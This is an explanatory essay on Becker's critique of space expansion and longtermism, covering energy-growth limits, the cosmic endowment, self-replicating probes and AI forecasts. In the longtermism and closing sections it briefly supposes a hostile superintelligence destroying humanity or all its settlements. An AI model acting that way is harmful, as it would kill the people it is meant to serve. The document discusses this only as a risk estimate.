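Becker's reply uses the same arithmetic. Growth at 3% a year is exponential, with the quantity doubling about every 23 years. According to Undark, the book borrows the futurist Ray Kurzweil's example of lily pads that keep doubling until they cover a pond, and Becker points out that they stop there because the pond is full.

Energy use reaches a limit L after ln(L/P) ÷ ln(1 + r) years, where P is present use and r is the yearly growth rate. The table starts from 20 terawatts and rounds its answers to the nearest 50 years. Sunlight reaching Earth is about 174,000 terawatts, and the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. For all the stars in the observable universe, the table uses a rough figure of 10⁴⁸ watts. If that figure is ten times too low, the answer for 3% growth rises by only 78 years.

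| Growth per year | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output | All starlight in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 years | 3,050 years | 8,050 years |
| 2.3% | 400 years | 1,350 years | 3,500 years |
| 3% | 300 years | 1,050 years | 2,700 years |

The figures Becker gave Hendrix for 3% growth were less precise. He put Earth's limit a little early, at "a couple hundred years", and the other two limits somewhat late. In the book he gives 1,350 years for the Sun, which implies 2.3% growth. Do the Math also gives 1,350 years at that rate.

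The 3% rate is close to the historical one. Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) found that American energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. But *Personal Energy Cubes*, also from Do the Math, acknowledges that energy use has obviously departed from that curve in recent decades. Slower growth would still reach the same limits, but later.

The Sun's entire output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Energy use growing at 3% a year would climb from one to the other in about 730 years. Bezos has called the solar system's resources and solar power "unlimited for all practical purposes", as quoted in Quartz's *Jeff Bezos explains how his space company Blue Origin will save civilization*. That is a fair description for a population of a trillion, but endless growth would exceed the supply.

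O'Neill calculated that if population kept growing at the rate of the late 1960s, the asteroids would provide enough building material for about 500 years, and the moons of the outer planets for perhaps 500 more. He hoped population growth would slow long before then.

The speed of light sets a tighter limit than Becker's sum does. After t years, people spreading out from Earth can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light years. Its volume grows as t³, so its growth rate is 3/t a year, which is 30% after ten years, 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. From about a century onwards, the region within reach grows more slowly than 3% a year. Unused sunlight in the solar system would hide the problem for a long time. But suppose ships left today at the speed of light and captured the whole output of every star they passed. Demand growing at 3% would still overtake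 supply after roughly 1,600 years. (This calculation is separate from Becker's argument.)

### What the sum leaves standing

At 11,000 watts each, a trillion people would use 11,000 terawatts. That is 550 times what humanity uses now, but only one part in 35 billion of the Sun's output. Becker's arithmetic therefore counts against the idea that they could go on growing, but not against a trillion people living in space. A better objection to the number is that there may never be that many people. Murphy notes that more than two-thirds of humanity lives in countries where birth rates are too low to maintain the population. Even if world population grew by a steady 1% a year, it would take about 480 years to reach a trillion.

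Bezos could reasonably reply that several more centuries of growth are worth having even if they end, but he usually claims more than that. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, that people could argue about when humanity has to move out into the solar system, but not about whether. Growth in energy use must also end eventually, and only the timing is open to argument. If "stasis" is as bad as he says, expansion only leaves later generations to face it.

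Perhaps the economy could keep growing after energy use levelled off. Becker told Hendrix that economic growth is generally tied to growth in energy use, but the link is looser than that suggests. Americans used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, while their economy grew by more than half. This was partly because factories moved abroad, but people also bought more efficient machines and spent more on services.

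Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), the sequel to Murphy's calculation, gives the price of energy as one reason to doubt that this can last. Suppose energy takes up 8% of world spending today, and its supply and price stay fixed while the economy grows by 3% a year. In three centuries it would take up about 0.001%, and one very rich person could buy the whole supply, which everybody needs to stay alive. Sellers would raise the price well before then, so energy would keep a substantial share of spending, and growth would have to come from getting more value out of each unit of energy.

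People might keep the economy growing for a long time without using more energy, because a better song or medicine need not take more energy to produce than a worse one. But it is hard to believe they could do so forever. If the economy grew 2% a year, it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. The Milky Way has fewer atoms than that, so each atom would have to support more than today's world economy.

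But an end to growth in energy use needn't mean the future that Bezos fears. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, an enthusiastic review from Making New Worlds, reports that the book quotes him as saying a "stasis world" would mean population control and energy rationing. Yet giving ten billion people his 11,000 watts each would take 110 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre could supply that from an area about the size of Argentina. Energy use would have to grow more than fivefold to reach that level, but it could then stop growing without leaving anybody poor, and science, medicine and art could keep improving.

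The reviewer also finds it ironic that advocates of space settlement dislike sustainability, since settlers would depend on it more than anyone. A cylinder has a fixed area, a fixed stock of air and a maximum population. Its residents could build another one nearby, but they would still have to limit their numbers and recycle almost everything in their own.

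## Does the physics undermine the cosmic endowment and the AI futures tied to it?

The longtermist argument requires the future to hold a very large number of people, but it doesn't require growth to last forever. Longtermists estimate that number by multiplying the stars within reach by the energy each one gives off and the lives a unit of energy can support. Becker objects to both the physics and the moral conclusions longtermists draw from the result, and his moral objections are stronger.

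### Counting the endowment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of the sum in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, so it could hold 10²³ people at once if an average star could support ten billion.

He made a far larger estimate for digital minds, hypothetical conscious minds that run on computers. He supposed that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. Each star would then support 10²⁵ minds. The Sun's output would give each of them about 40 watts, roughly twice what a human brain uses.

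The accelerating expansion of space limits how many stars anyone could reach. Even light that leaves Earth today will never arrive at the farthest galaxies astronomers can see. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with a combined power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The right-hand column below shows the results of applying Bostrom's assumptions to Ord's figures.

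| Alive at one time | Virgo Supercluster (Bostrom) | All reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| Biological people | 10²³ | 10³² |
| Digital minds | 10³⁸ | 10⁴⁵ |

If 10⁴⁵ digital minds were alive at any given time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10⁵² lives in all. Bostrom reached the same total with a different calculation in 2013, and it is the figure Becker attacks.

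### What the laws of physics take away

Becker told Duran that the speed of light will keep people from living outside the solar system. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, and Voyager 1, travelling at 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to cover that distance. But a ship could make the trip in 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light, which the laws of physics allow.

He also said on StarTalk that tech billionaires want Dyson spheres, vast arrays of solar collectors, around every star in the observable universe. Nobody could build them around every star, because less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are within reach, but the cosmic endowment already excludes the unreachable ones. Slower ships would shrink the endowment further. Ord calculates that ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

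Expansion also means that bringing matter together takes a lot of energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which Ćirković wrote with two Oxford researchers, describes a civilization that burns some of its matter to haul in the rest. The civilization would keep 35% of the mass within reach, or 7.7% if its colonies had spread at the speed of light.

Becker's other physical objection is the second law of thermodynamics. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, always increases overall, so usable energy runs down. As he explained to Hendrix, life needs low-entropy energy, and eventually there will be none left. This rules out living forever. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a physics paper on the far future, likewise finds eternal life for material beings implausible in any universe. But the second law doesn't rule out a finite endowment, and Becker himself puts the end trillions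 upon trillions of years away.

The second law also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each of a digital mind's 10¹⁷ operations a second erased a hundred bits, the minimum would be 0.03 watts. Bostrom's estimate allows more than a thousand times that. (Becker does not make this calculation.)

### Sending probes instead of people

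Ord concedes that journeys between galaxies would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Machines would not need air, food or gravity. Radiation damages electronics, but a probe could carry spare parts and repair itself.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed such a project in *Eternity in six hours*. It starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and make collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam back power for more mining. On their assumptions, this takes Mercury apart in 31 years. This exponential growth ends when the planet runs out, as Becker says such growth must, but by then the collectors surround the Sun.

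Launchers then fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, which would land on an asteroid and use its material to build copies of itself and much larger machines. Armstrong and Sandberg took the idea from nature, where an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak. In the fusion-powered version, a 15-tonne probe travels at 80% of the speed of light, and nearly all its mass is fuel for stopping. Sending two to each of 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's energy output.

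Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years of sunlight instead of six hours, which is still very little time compared with the journey.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the plan. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. They calculate that reaching the farthest galaxies would take 31 probes. If the dust were ten times denser, the number would rise to almost 10¹⁵, although 31 would still be enough for galaxies a tenth as far away. Dust inside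 the Milky Way may also prevent launches directly from the Sun, so the probes might have to launch from bases outside the galaxy.

The design makes it hard to argue that physics forbids intergalactic settlement. But it assumes that people can eventually automate any task and copy anything nature does, so it leaves open how likely anyone is to manage it.

### Would digital minds count?

Becker's objection to uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, is that "We are our bodies." He told Duran that nobody can transfer a consciousness out of a body. If he is right, billionaires can't escape death by uploading themselves. But the endowment doesn't require uploading, because new minds could originate in computers. They would count toward its value if they were conscious and had lives worth living.

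No one knows whether a computer could be conscious, and we can't find out from the speed of light or the second law of thermodynamics. If computers can't be conscious, the reachable population would fall from 10⁴⁵ to 10³², a bigger loss than slow ships or cosmic expansion would cause. The settlers would also need biological bodies, which would bring back all the problems of keeping them alive.

### A billion times smaller

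Longtermists decide what to do now by multiplying the number of future lives by the probability that an action will save them. Suppose that spending $1 billion on preventing human extinction lowers its probability by one in a trillion. With 10⁵² lives at stake, that saves 10⁴⁰ lives on average. By a typical estimate, malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, so the same money spent on nets would save about 200,000 people.

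Now suppose that the estimate of future lives is a billion times too high. The table assumes that each population lasts a billion years.

| Assumed future | Lives | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds, all reachable stars | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁰ |
| The same, a billion times smaller | 10⁴³ | 10³¹ |
| Biological people, all reachable stars | 10³⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| The same, a billion times smaller | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
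| Ten billion people, on Earth only | 10¹⁷ | 100,000 |

The longtermist conclusion still easily holds after the cut. The nets would do more good only if nobody ever left Earth, and even then a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would be enough to outweigh them. Becker's forecast that people will stay on Earth is therefore the physical claim that matters most, but he would need to be almost perfectly certain of it. Even a 1 in 10²¹ chance that biological people settle the reachable stars would add a million lives to the expected total.

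A method that gives the same answer after such an enormous correction deserves suspicion. Becker objects, in a passage quoted in the political scientist Dave Karpf's review of the book, that longtermists rely on very small probabilities and that their estimates of these are "based on very little". Nobody can measure a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk of extinction, or even be sure of its direction, since a safety project might speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe. If spending on such a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, then however many stars there are, the average benefit is zero.

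Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If a large enough promise always outweighs your doubts, you have to hand over the wallet. Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, who summarizes and mostly rejects Becker's argument in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, dislikes this reasoning too, but he thinks it is hard to avoid for anyone who believes that morality means maximizing the total number of good experiences.

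Becker also draws on the philosopher David Thorstad, who points out that to last a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk of at most one in a billion a year. Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that ends or permanently ruins humanity's future, at one in six over the next century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would last about six centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 60 billion future lives, so reducing the risk by one in a trillion would save almost nobody. Thorstad's objection therefore reduces the endowment far more than the speed of light does.

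A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's post replies that independent settlements would lower the risk. If ten settlements each had an independent one-in-six chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing them all would be one in 60 million. This assumes people can establish the settlements, which Becker denies. The commenter also accepts that a hostile AI might destroy all of them.

One can also reject the sum's moral premise that creating a happy person is a gain comparable to saving one, which philosophers call the total view. Becker rejects it and calls the underlying ethics "ethical Taylorism", after the factory-efficiency movement. Anyone who agrees with him can accept Ord's count of the stars and still prefer to spend the money on the nets.

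### Why superintelligence is part of the plan

Plans to dismantle Mercury generally rely on machines rather than human engineers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that AI and self-copying machines will arrive within the next few millennia, while technology executives expect AI to open up space much sooner. According to Becker on StarTalk, Sam Altman has said that in ten years graduates will have jobs exploring the solar system, and that AI will find new laws of physics that remove present limits. Musk has also argued that AI needs space. When SpaceX bought xAI, he said AI would need more power than Earth could readily supply, and he described a million orbiting data centres as a first step towards using the Sun's full output.

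The endowment is also a reason to rank the danger of AI above almost everything else. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the loss would include all the lives that might have followed. Becker mocks the resulting claim that funding AI safety research is trillions of times more cost-effective than preventing malaria.

But the same reasoning doesn't support a race to build superintelligence. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range, so waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of survival by that much. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Becker has reason to discuss longtermists and technology executives together, since they share many hopes, but the endowment argument weighs against the executives' push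 for speed.

### Becker's forecasts about AI

Kurzweil expects a "singularity" in about 2045, when self-improving AI will transform civilization. He bases this partly on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Becker replies on StarTalk that Moore's law was never a law of nature. Chip companies had to spend more and more for each doubling, and a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. Gordon Moore himself estimated in 2010 that the trend would end within 10 or 20 years, as Undark notes.

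Becker is right about transistors, but AI can improve in other ways. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That trend must end too, but nobody knows where. The human brain achieves human intelligence on 20 watts, and no known physical law makes that level of intelligence the maximum.

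Becker argued that progress must have limits, but in 2025 he also made claims about AI itself. He told Hendrix that human-level AI would not arrive within the four years Altman had predicted, at least not "in a meaningful way". On StarTalk he called the idea of a godlike AI incoherent, partly because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can increase. He also said that AI could not drive a car without human supervision.

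Altman's four years run until early 2029, so that forecast is still open. The others look weaker than they did. In December 2026, GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, the mathematics of shape. Waymo's cars give more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune, although remote staff can still assist them and California barred them from freeways in November 2026.

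AI self-improvement is no longer purely hypothetical either. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is far from a singularity, but it shows that AI can speed up its own development even if intelligence isn't a single number.

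This weakens Becker's case wherever it depends on nobody knowing how to build something. A machine that can help solve a famous problem in mathematics might also help design a better reactor or a closed life-support system. It would still have to test them, and thinking faster can't shorten a trial of whether a probe lasts a thousand years. Better engineering also can't get a signal to the nearest star in under 4.2 years, reverse the second law or make 3% growth last forever. Altman's hope for new physics doesn't help much, because, as Becker points out, new laws often add limits, such as the maximum speed that Einstein found and Newton hadn't known about.

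### Impossible and dangerous

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He asks why companies should be regulated to stop them building superintelligence if it is a fantasy, and how space settlement can drain money from better causes if people are not leaving Earth. By analogy, he says he loses no sleep over vampires, though they would be very dangerous if they existed.

The charge about space fails. A project can use up money and labour without ever succeeding, and an impossible one may use up more because it never finishes. On AI, Ćirković would have a contradiction if Becker feared what a working superintelligence would do while denying that there could be one. But he quotes no passage in which Becker calls for rules to prevent superintelligence, and Becker's stated worry is about the believers. They "make business decisions and influence policy decisions" on the strength of a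 delusion, he told Duran. (People who don't believe in vampires can still object to paying for a national garlic reserve.)

Becker gave Hendrix the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, so it should use even more energy to develop advanced AI, which would then solve the problem. That energy use would still have caused emissions if the AI never arrived.

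Becker's position is consistent but depends heavily on his being right about AI. He told StarTalk that superintelligence isn't coming and that this is good news. If someone gives even a 1% chance to superintelligence arriving and killing everyone, the expected toll is 80 million deaths among people alive today, not counting future lives.
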